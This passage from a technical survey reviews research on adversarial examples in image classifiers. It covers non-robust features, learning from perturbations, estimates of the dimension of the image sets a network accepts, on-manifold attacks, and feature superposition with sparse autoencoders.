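Nakkiran's images fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. The usual attack gave mixed results. With δ = 8, the new network's predictions followed the visible content more often than the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How much networks rely on non-robust features thus depends on details of the attack and training.

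Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data can be classified robustly. The task was to distinguish all-black from all-white images with a little pixel noise. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per value. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and a ResNet18 that had memorized nearly all of them failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

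In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that some adversarial examples are just bugs, but argued that fixing the bugs won't be enough because networks will still use non-robust features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their view of transfer, since the examples that didn't fool other networks also weren't useful for training them.

The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust partner with the same value on all natural images. For example, one could add to furriness a term that is zero on every natural image but changes sharply under a tiny perturbation. The sum is useful and non-robust, though only the furriness makes it useful. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such features, but reply that these features can't explain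 the experiment. They argue that an attack would reverse only the added term, so a new network would learn to link furriness with the wrong class and fail on natural images, unlike the network in the experiment.

Another objection, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute to Eric Wallace, is that the new network may just be learning to imitate the old one, which is called distillation. They reply that the new network can't be copying weights, because the result holds across architectures. They say that copying features would fit their own hypothesis, because features that were useless on natural images would give poor accuracy there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another account, based on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

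### When learning from perturbations works

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed a simple case mathematically. Their network has one hidden layer, distinguishes two classes and trains for an unlimited time. Its N training images xₙ have labels yₙ of 1 or −1 and are nearly at right angles to one another. By an earlier theorem, such a network labels a new image z by the sign of

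F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·z)

where the λₙ are positive weights. Each training image votes for its own class, with more say if it resembles z. The most efficient attack follows the gradient of F, which is Σₙ λₙyₙxₙ. The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. It may look like noise, but it contains a trace of every image.

A new network trained on the perturbed and relabelled images then labels z by the sign of

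Σₙ μₙ tₙ (xₙ·z) / Σₙ μₙ + ε F(z) / ‖Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

where tₙ is the new label of image n, μₙ is its new weight and ε is the length of the perturbations. The part before the plus sign comes from the visible, mislabelled images. The part after it comes from the perturbations and always agrees with the original network.

With random targets, the contributions of the mislabelled images largely cancel. If z resembles all the training images slightly, the images' total contribution is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, while the perturbations contribute an amount of order d/√N. With enough images, the perturbations therefore outweigh the images. The images can still dominate if z strongly resembles a few of them and has little in common with the rest, because those few may have the wrong labels.

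Kumano and colleagues' main theorem doesn't cover fixed targets, but their formula can be applied to an idealised case in which the images have equal lengths and weights, are exactly at right angles to one another, and all receive the opposite label. In that case, the new network classifies z correctly whenever the original network did, provided that ε is large enough for the perturbations to fool the original network on its training images.

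The theory also covers perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs, and predicts that a network can learn to classify natural images without being trained on any. Using noise also prevents the background of a training image from revealing the target class, as a horse in the background of a frog photograph could if the target class were "horse".

Real photographs are far from at right angles to one another. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allowed any data but required a very wide hidden layer. They proved that the old and new networks probably agree on an image if simplified versions of both give it the same label and neither is close to undecided. Larger perturbations and more training images make these conditions easier to meet. They also cite an experiment in which a network trained only on mislabelled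 adversarial images reached 77% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The proofs still cover only two-class networks with one hidden layer, so they explain how the effect can arise but not the accuracy of a deep network.

### Sorting adversarial examples

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with different random starting weights and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. They then compared these averages for an image before and after the attack:

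score = D(before, after) / typical D between ordinary images of the original and target classes

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means that the four networks' outputs differ as much between the two versions as between, say, an ordinary cat and an ordinary deer. A score near 0 means that the attack hardly affected these networks, so the example exploits a quirk of one network. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs.

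These are the results for ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10, counting only attacks that succeeded:

| Training | δ | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Robust | 8 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Robust | 16 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Robust | 32 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

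The weakest attacks mostly found bugs, while attacks at the common bound of δ = 8 almost always affected the other standard networks too. On photographs of house numbers, the share of successful attacks on a standard network that scored below 0.1 was 34.7% at δ = 3 and 10.3% at δ = 8. The 0.1 cut-off is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. With a stricter cut-off of 0.01, the share of bugs on CIFAR-10 at δ = 1 falls to 23.1%.

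Two checks support the measure. Crawford and colleagues repeated the fixed-target experiment and got 33.4% accuracy on ordinary images, but only 7.8% when they used examples built by Nakkiran's method. They also altered both kinds of adversarial image with the small random shifts, flips, rotations and colour changes the network had seen in training. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images kept their target label, while 85.7% of those built by Nakkiran's method were classified correctly again.

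The kinds also respond to different defences. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without much loss of accuracy. At δ = 1, it cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the perturbation needed to manipulate the shared features still had an average length of 0.38, the same as with standard training. Robust training raised that length to 1.61.

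The score measures only whether similar networks react to the same perturbation. The four comparison networks had the same architecture, training data and training method as the attacked network. If that architecture made them all sensitive to a pattern that doesn't help classify photographs, the pattern would still score as a feature of the data. The relabelled-data experiment is stronger evidence, because the new network has to classify ordinary images correctly.

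### Copied representations as training data

All the experiments so far used label adversaries, but Ilyas and colleagues also made training sets by matching representations. They started from a random training image, altered it to match a guide photograph's representation at the layer before the class scores, and gave it the guide's label. They set no bound on the perturbation. When they matched representations in a standard network, the results still tended to look more like the source than the guide. These are the accuracies of new networks with standard training on CIFAR-10:

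| Training images | Ordinary test images | Perturbations up to length 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Matched in a standard network, from other photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% |
| Matched in a standard network, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% |
| Matched in a robust network, from other photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% |

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in the second row and got 81.5%. Altering an image to copy a representation therefore seems to add patterns that help a new network recognise ordinary photographs.

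These patterns are much less useful for other kinds of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made similar images, but limited the perturbations to a length of 0.5 when they matched representations in a standard network. They used the images to train an ordinary classifier and three networks that learn without labels: one matches different crops of the same picture, one fills in missing patches, and one removes noise. They added a simple classifier to each label-free network and tested it on ordinary images. They then divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy after training on ordinary photographs, so a score of 1 means no loss. For CIFAR-10 images, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 when the images were matched in a standard network and 0.791 when they were matched in a robust one. For images from a larger set of small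 photographs, matched in a standard network, the ordinary classifier scored 0.645 and the noise-removal network scored 0.141.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This is consistent with the finding that these features predict labels. A network that fills in missing patches gains little from reproducing a pattern too faint to see, so it may not learn the pattern even if doing so would help a classifier. But the result makes it harder to describe these features as general knowledge about what dogs look like. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the philosophical question of whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts.

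None of these teams combined representation matching with fixed targets. They paired sources and guides at random, so faint but robust traces of the guide could have leaked into the images, as Goh found for label attacks. A stricter experiment would tightly bound the perturbations, match every car to a dog, every dog to a ship and so on, and label each image with its guide's class. If a new network trained on these images recognised ordinary dogs, the altered cars would have to contain patterns that real dogs share. If it classified ordinary cars as dogs, the matches would probably depend on quirks of the network that produced them.

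The experiment would also need an untrained network for comparison. In the earlier example of a linear layer with random weights, the perturbation that produces a match is a faint, incomplete copy of the difference between the two photographs. A new network might learn something about dogs from such copies even though the network used for matching was never trained.

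## Measuring the set of images a network accepts

Each search for a feature adversary or a metamer is for a single image. Salvatore and colleagues ran a similar search up to a million times per class to study the whole set of images that a network confidently puts in that class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. They estimated that in standard networks this manifold extends in nearly as many dimensions as there are pixel values, whereas photographs of the same class vary in only 10 or 20 dimensions. They argue that this explains adversarial examples, because if the images that a network classifies as cats fill most of image space, any photograph of a dog must have one nearby.

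### Sampling the set

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the perceptual manifold of class c is

all images x with p(c | x) > 0.9

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. Because its members need only share a label, this set is much larger than any one fibre. For ImageNet networks, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.8. For CLIP, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption.

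To sample the set, they used projected gradient ascent to increase log p(c | x), starting each search from noise with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search has no perturbation bound but stops at the first image that qualifies, so each sample lies just inside the edge of the set, at a point that depends on the starting noise.

### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio measures how evenly a collection of points spreads over different directions. It uses the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D of the points' covariance matrix, which are the variances along D perpendicular directions:

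participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

In three dimensions, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3 for variances of 1, 1 and 1, and 4²/16 = 1 for variances of 4, 0 and 0. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the points vary in all three directions, but the ratio is only 6²/18 = 2 because one direction has most of the variance.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds a number m is m⁻ᵈ. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 1% further than the first for 82% of points, but in 500 dimensions for only 0.7%. Salvatore and colleagues chose the d that best fitted the ratios they observed. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so they treat the high values as lower bounds.

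### Thousands of dimensions against about twenty

These are their estimates for the accepted images and for real photographs:

| Network | Pixel values | Accepted images: participation ratio | Accepted images: two neighbours | Photographs: participation ratio | Photographs: two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
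| CLIP, small pictures, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 | – |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

For CLIP, a caption of random letters gave practically the same dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and the accepted images looked like noise for both captions.

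The team also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack with δ = 8. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks, whose two-neighbour estimate was about 150. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

The ratio also varied between classes within the same network. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these classes looked like the animals.

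The spatial frequencies followed a similar pattern. Images accepted by standard networks had a flat power spectrum, like static. The spectra fell more steeply for more robust networks, but none fully matched the 1/f² fall of photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the directions in which accepted images varied most were barely closer to those of photographs than chance would produce.

### A toy model of distance

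To connect dimension with adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the accepted set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. They derived an approximate squared distance from a random image to this ellipsoid:

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d directions, and each of these adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The other term is how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining d directions.

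Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii uniformly from 6 to 30, so R ≈ 19.3. With D = 3,072, the two extremes work out like this:

- For d = 20, the missing directions contribute 3,052/6 ≈ 509. The other term is zero, because √(20/6) ≈ 1.8 is smaller than R.
- For d = 3,072, there are no missing directions. The other term is (√512 − 19.3)² ≈ 3.3² ≈ 11.

For comparison, two random images have an expected squared distance of 512. Salvatore and colleagues give about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids, which agrees with the formula, but about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The full-dimensional figure differs from the formula's because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R. Here R is 19.3, but the ellipsoid extends only 6 in some directions. Calculating the distance to the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, so the published 50 is right for this shape and the formula's value is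 too low.

The toy model supports the claim that a larger set is closer to everything, but a set can have full dimension and still be small. A full-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 would be at a squared distance of about 507, almost as far away as a single point. Even the large ellipsoid is too far away for an attack with δ = 8, which can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3, so the model doesn't reproduce perturbations too faint to see.

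### How much comes from the starting noise?

The dimension estimates for real networks have a more basic problem, because they partly measure the search rather than the set of accepted images. The following argument is an inference from the definitions and the published numbers, except where a source is named.

Strictly, the accepted set has dimension 3,072 for every CIFAR-10 network, robust or not. If class probabilities change continuously with the pixels and an image has a probability of 0.95, then all sufficiently similar images have a probability above 0.9. The set therefore contains a small solid region around each of its members, so it is not the thin surface that the word "manifold" suggests. The dimension estimates can only describe how a finite sample spreads out.

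For standard networks, that spread is almost exactly the spread of the starting noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived how the participation ratio depends on the number of samples. When every pixel is observed, their law becomes

1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value)

A million samples of unmodified uniform noise would therefore give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and 130,800 for full-size ones, close to the reported values of about 3,060 and over 130,000. CLIP's 135,000 would take about 1.3 million samples of pure noise. The flat power spectrum is also that of the starting noise. The variances cluster around 0.1 for standard networks because uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction.

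A different starting point should then give a different dimension, and a critical post on the blog mindthemanifold reports that it does. When the searches started from a uniform colour, the participation ratio was about 3 and the two-neighbour estimate was about 13. If each search started from a different random colour, the starting images would vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so their participation ratio could not exceed 3. The post describes itself as an early version, but the result is what one would expect if the searches barely moved from their starting images.

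This also weakens one of Salvatore and colleagues' two tests. They predicted that sets of lower dimension would be further from a random image, and found that the squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. But the dimension and the distance both come from the same search. Each sample is its starting noise plus a change, so if the change is small, the samples must keep the noise's high participation ratio, and a short distance will always come with a high dimension.

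When the changes are large, the ratio falls only if the search pushes different starting images towards common patterns. The values of 80 to 250 for robust networks are therefore more informative than the 3,060 for the standard one. These lower values imply that the search replaced most of the noise with patterns that the samples share, and in a few classes people can recognize those patterns.

However, the cut-off may exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to photographs they label correctly, so a cut-off of 0.9 excludes most of them and forces the search to go further. Standard networks often give photographs at least 95% confidence. The cut-off for CLIP is also about twice the similarity that photographs usually have with simple captions. A fairer comparison would set each network's cut-off at its typical confidence on photographs.

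#### The wrong comparison for people

Photographs also cover only some of the images that people would accept as cats. People can still recognise a cat after a little random noise changes every pixel, so the set they accept is full-dimensional too, in the strict sense.

A little noise hardly affects the participation ratio, though. Suppose photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25 on the 0–255 scale, raises the ratio only to about 13. The two-neighbour estimate is much more sensitive to such noise because it depends on the smallest distances in the sample.

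Cat pictures that still contain much of their starting noise would be more comparable to the networks' samples. Under the same assumptions, an even blend of photographs and uniform noise has a participation ratio of about 54. A blend with 70% noise has a ratio of about 560, although people might not recognise all of those pictures. mindthemanifold reports about 250 from both estimators for recognisable objects surrounded by strong noise. The most robust networks may therefore be much closer to people than a comparison of 250 with 10 suggests.

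#### The finding that remains

Even without the dimension estimates, the experiments show that almost any random image is close to one that a standard network confidently classifies as a cat. The same is true of photographs. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs of other classes and searched for images that the networks accepted as trucks, the distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. Robust networks required much larger changes.

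It is less clear that this closeness explains adversarial examples. A network has low robust accuracy when small changes can move photographs into other classes, so measuring the distance to those classes is nearly the same as measuring robustness. The experiments also don't establish that the accepted sets have an enormous volume. As mindthemanifold points out, a set of thin tubes or scattered specks could come close to every image and still have very little volume.

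### Cutting the set with random planes

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started the search from a training image of another class rather than from noise, and restricted it to a random flat slice through that image. A slice with more dimensions gives the search more freedom, so they looked for the smallest number of dimensions, d*, at which the search typically reached a probability of 50% for the target class. They estimated the set's dimension as 3,072 − d*.

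The reasoning is based on flat surfaces, which generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the surrounding space. In three dimensions, a line generally meets a plane, since 1 + 2 = 3, but two lines usually miss each other. For standard CIFAR-10 networks, d* was so small that the estimated dimension was over 3,000 for every class. The choice of starting images made no difference.

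The accepted set isn't flat, so this method measures how large the set looks from the starting image. For a full-dimensional ball of radius r whose centre is at distance L, the theory that Fort and colleagues use gives an effective dimension of about 3,072 × (r/L)². If r is half of L, the effective dimension is about 768. The measure depends on both the set's size and its distance from the starting image, so it suits the study of adversarial examples better than a strict dimension would.

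It also gave the opposite trend. Networks that were more robust to random noise, blur and other ordinary image damage had accepted sets of higher dimension. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. The exception was averaging several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

The two studies measured different kinds of robustness, so they don't directly contradict each other. A large cat region that surrounds photographs of cats helps a network tolerate noise in them, whereas one that comes close to photographs of dogs makes attacks easier. A single number for the region's size can't distinguish these cases. Reducing the dimension of accepted sets is therefore not a reliable way to make a network robust, and Salvatore and colleagues' evidence from 18 networks is only correlational.

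### How many dimensions do photographs have?

The other figure in the comparison, the 10 or 20 dimensions of photographs, is also disputed. The best evidence for a low number comes from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, which used the distances between each image and its 3 to 20 nearest neighbours to estimate 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. The researchers checked the method on pictures from an image generator with only ten adjustable inputs and got estimates of around ten. They also found that networks needed more examples to learn from generated images of higher intrinsic dimension, while increasing the number of pixels made little difference.

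Different estimators of intrinsic dimension can disagree widely. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight of them on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Only the lighting and the two coordinates of the camera's position varied, so the dimension should have been 3, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For images of the handwritten digit 1, they ranged from about 8 to 85. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a set of photographs taken at several light levels, warns that the two-neighbour method tends to underestimate high dimensions and is sensitive to noise, so it compares the estimates between light levels and doesn't rely on their absolute values.

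A single estimate for a whole collection also hides differences in dimension between classes. Salvatore and colleagues avoided this by measuring each class separately, but images within a class may differ just as much.

Guth and colleagues measured the dimension around individual pictures, using greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Suppose that someone adds noise of variance t to a picture x, producing y, and that the best possible denoising program then estimates the original as x̂(y). Their effective dimension is

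d(x, t) = (1/t) × average of ‖x − x̂(y)‖²

If the pictures near x form a flat 20-dimensional sheet, the program can remove all the noise pointing away from the sheet. It can't remove the noise along the sheet, because that noise leads to other plausible pictures. The remaining squared error is 20t, and the formula gives 20.

The effective dimension depended on both the picture and the amount of noise. For noise variances from a billionth to a hundredth, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it could take almost any value up to the full 4,096. Small objects on blank backgrounds had low-dimensional neighbourhoods, while pictures full of dense texture had nearly full-dimensional ones. The results for the faintest noise are less certain, because image files can't record such small differences. But a perturbation with δ = 8 has a variance of at most about a thousandth, which is well inside the range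 where the dimensions varied widely.

*The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) had found a related effect within pictures. At any one location, the responses of edge-detecting filters tended to vary together in only a few ways. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomised the positions of the waves that make up a picture, which preserves its power spectrum but destroys its edges. The low dimension therefore depended on the picture's content, not just its spectrum.

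Guth and colleagues' probability model also gives a more direct estimate of how much of image space photographs occupy. It implies that about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible pictures at this size are natural, or about one in 10⁴⁶⁸⁰. But 20 numbers with 256 levels each could specify only about 10⁴⁸ pictures, and specifying 10⁵¹⁸⁰ would take about 2,150 such numbers, more than half the number of pixels.

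This is consistent with the lower estimates, which measure different things. The participation ratio mostly reflects the broad patterns that carry most of the contrast, and neighbour distances depend on how densely the collection covers the possible pictures. The count of natural pictures includes every small variation in grass or gravel. The count is more relevant than the participation ratio to an argument about volume, and by that count the set of natural pictures is far larger than "20-dimensional" suggests.

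### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If photographs did lie on a thin surface, one could ask whether adversarial examples leave it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset in which the surface was known, using a program that shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For each label adversary, they searched for the closest image that the program could produce from the same letter and typeface by changing those four settings.

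The closest letter to each label adversary was almost always the original image, so the adversary's distance from the surface was about the same as the length of the perturbation. This means the perturbation was almost at a right angle to the surface. The results were similar on handwritten characters, where the team approximated the surface using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

This confirms that these label adversaries are off-manifold in pixel space, but not that they fool the network because they leave the surface. The letters had six adjustable settings and 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would have on average only 6/784, or 0.8%, of its squared length along the surface. Almost any faint pattern, including harmless noise, would therefore leave the surface at nearly a right angle. The result may also not carry over to photographs. Under Guth and colleagues' model, most small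 changes to a picture of gravel are plausible, so the plausible images around it may not form a thin surface that a perturbation could leave.

Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples without leaving the surface. They used a generator, dec, that turns a short code z into an image, and changed the code instead of the pixels:

maximise the network's error on dec(z + ζ) over changes ζ, with |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every number i in the code

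For real images, they trained a separate generator for each class, so that a changed 8 would remain an 8. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually altered the pixels more.

These on-manifold examples behaved like ordinary mistakes. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the networks made fewer errors on new images and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, while the ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed. Training on the on-manifold examples also improved accuracy on new images, most clearly for the letters, where the generator was exact. For photographs of faces, most of the supposed on-manifold examples didn't look realistic because the generators were so imperfect.

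Salvatore and colleagues cite this work as evidence that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples. That is true if the term is used broadly, since some adversarial examples are plausible images that the network has not learned to classify. But the faint patterns that ordinary attacks produce seem to be a separate problem, because in these experiments more training data reduced the on-manifold errors but left the networks about as vulnerable to the patterns as before.

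## Interfering features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who interpret networks usually describe a representation as a sum of features, such as fur, wheels or grass, each with its own direction in the layer's space. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, but then their directions have to overlap. This is called superposition, and it may help explain why faint patterns have such large effects and why more training data doesn't remove this sensitivity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that even with unlimited data, a network may do best by packing in extra features, which leaves it vulnerable to adversarial attack.

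### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, so the representation is h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summing over all other features i

The first term is the feature's own strength and the rest is interference. On ordinary pictures the interference is usually small, because few features are active at once and their directions overlap only slightly. In 512 dimensions, for example, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.044.

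Now suppose that a "dog" direction overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 other features. In a photograph of a car, four of those features are active with strength 1, so the dog readout is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, although there is no dog. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.3 from the readout and setting negative results to zero. But if an attacker raises all 400 features by just 0.05 each, this adds

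400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.0

and the readout becomes 1.2, or 0.9 after the subtraction. A real dog feature with strength 1 and no interference would give only 0.7.

Raising the dog feature itself by 0.05 would have raised the readout by only 0.05, and 400 random changes of that size would typically shift it by about 0.05 in either direction. The attack works because all the contributions have the same sign, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum of pixels. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack closely followed the number of features per dimension in toy networks that squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it.

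### Predicting the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation best exploits the overlaps between features. In their artificial task, the input contains one or more numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so they can recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. The network computes h = Wx and gives class c the score w_c·h. h has fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the class directions w_c can't all be at right angles to each other.

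A perturbation η changes the gap between the scores of classes B and A by

(w_B − w_A)·Wη = [Wᵀ(w_B − w_A)]·η

For a given length of η, the change is largest when η points along Wᵀ(w_B − w_A), so in the trained networks the attack changes each class's numbers in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_B − w_A.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional representation has three classes, with class 1 along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the representation along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with this movement is zero, and the attack doesn't change its score. If class 3 lies along (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −√2, and the attack sharply lowers its score, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. Such side effects could be why adversarial patterns look so arbitrary.

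Attacks found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted perturbation for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. The predicted perturbation, Wᵀ(w_B − w_A), is the gradient of the score gap, so a gradient attack on a linear network would follow it with or without superposition. The high similarities are therefore weaker evidence of superposition's role than they seem. However, with 90 classes, an attack that used no gradients still reached 0.55.

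The controls are better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The larger number of classes can't fully explain this drop, since accuracy under attack was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions.

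### Why attacks transfer

Interference could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If the second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, the earlier argument about linearly related encoders applies, and the two networks have exactly the same weaknesses.

Networks trained separately can develop similar arrangements if the data tightly constrain them. Stevinson and colleagues compared networks that started from different random weights. When the classes' numbers varied independently, the networks arranged their directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When all the classes were correlated in a fixed circular order, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. On this account, the images that matched a caption in one OpenCLIP architecture but not in another would have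 exploited overlaps that the two don't share.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

To see whether the same geometry matters for pictures, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the picture towards each uninvolved class, and compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and w_B − w_A. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten.

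Part of this pattern arises because the layer has only two dimensions. All ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so raising one must change the others in a largely fixed way, whereas a wider layer constrains them less.

A more serious difficulty is that widening the layer barely improved robustness. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 as the layer widened from two dimensions to ten, but accuracy under attack with δ = 2 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracies to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. Overlaps between class directions also seem to explain little of the vulnerability in these networks, though features in earlier layers may still interfere. The team claims only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

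If the altered car has exactly the dog's representation at FC7, every feature there has the same readout for both pictures, including any interference, so interference at that layer can't explain feature adversaries. The perturbation must take effect in earlier layers, where the features need not form a natural combination. Sabour and colleagues also found similarly close matches at FC7 in untrained networks, which complicates the interference explanation because those networks have no learned features to superpose.

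### Robust training in toy networks

If interference makes networks vulnerable, robust training should reduce it. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the company Goodfire tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They started with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Rarely active features seldom interfere with one another, so networks trained on sparser data store more of them. This let them control superposition by varying the sparsity of the data across 30 networks. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

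Robust training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks of the same size 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to test which would disappear under robust training. The networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested. This fits the idea that robust training discards non-robust features, but the design made the outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the adversarial perturbation depended on the size of the whole input. A rough calculation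 from the published settings gives a perturbation five to eight times as large as an active weak feature.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to discover them by rewriting each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It is a small extra network that computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b) and ĥ = W_dec z

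and learns to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here h is a representation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The code z has more entries than h, and each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature. The penalty, weighted by λ, keeps most entries at zero. TopK versions instead keep only the k largest entries. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

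These features are hypotheses about the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that just 29% of features in vision autoencoders had a close counterpart in another run that differed only in its random seed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that some features of trained autoencoders for CLIP showed clear concepts, but many at two of the four layers examined were ambiguous, and the trained autoencoders did not always differ clearly from ones with random weights.

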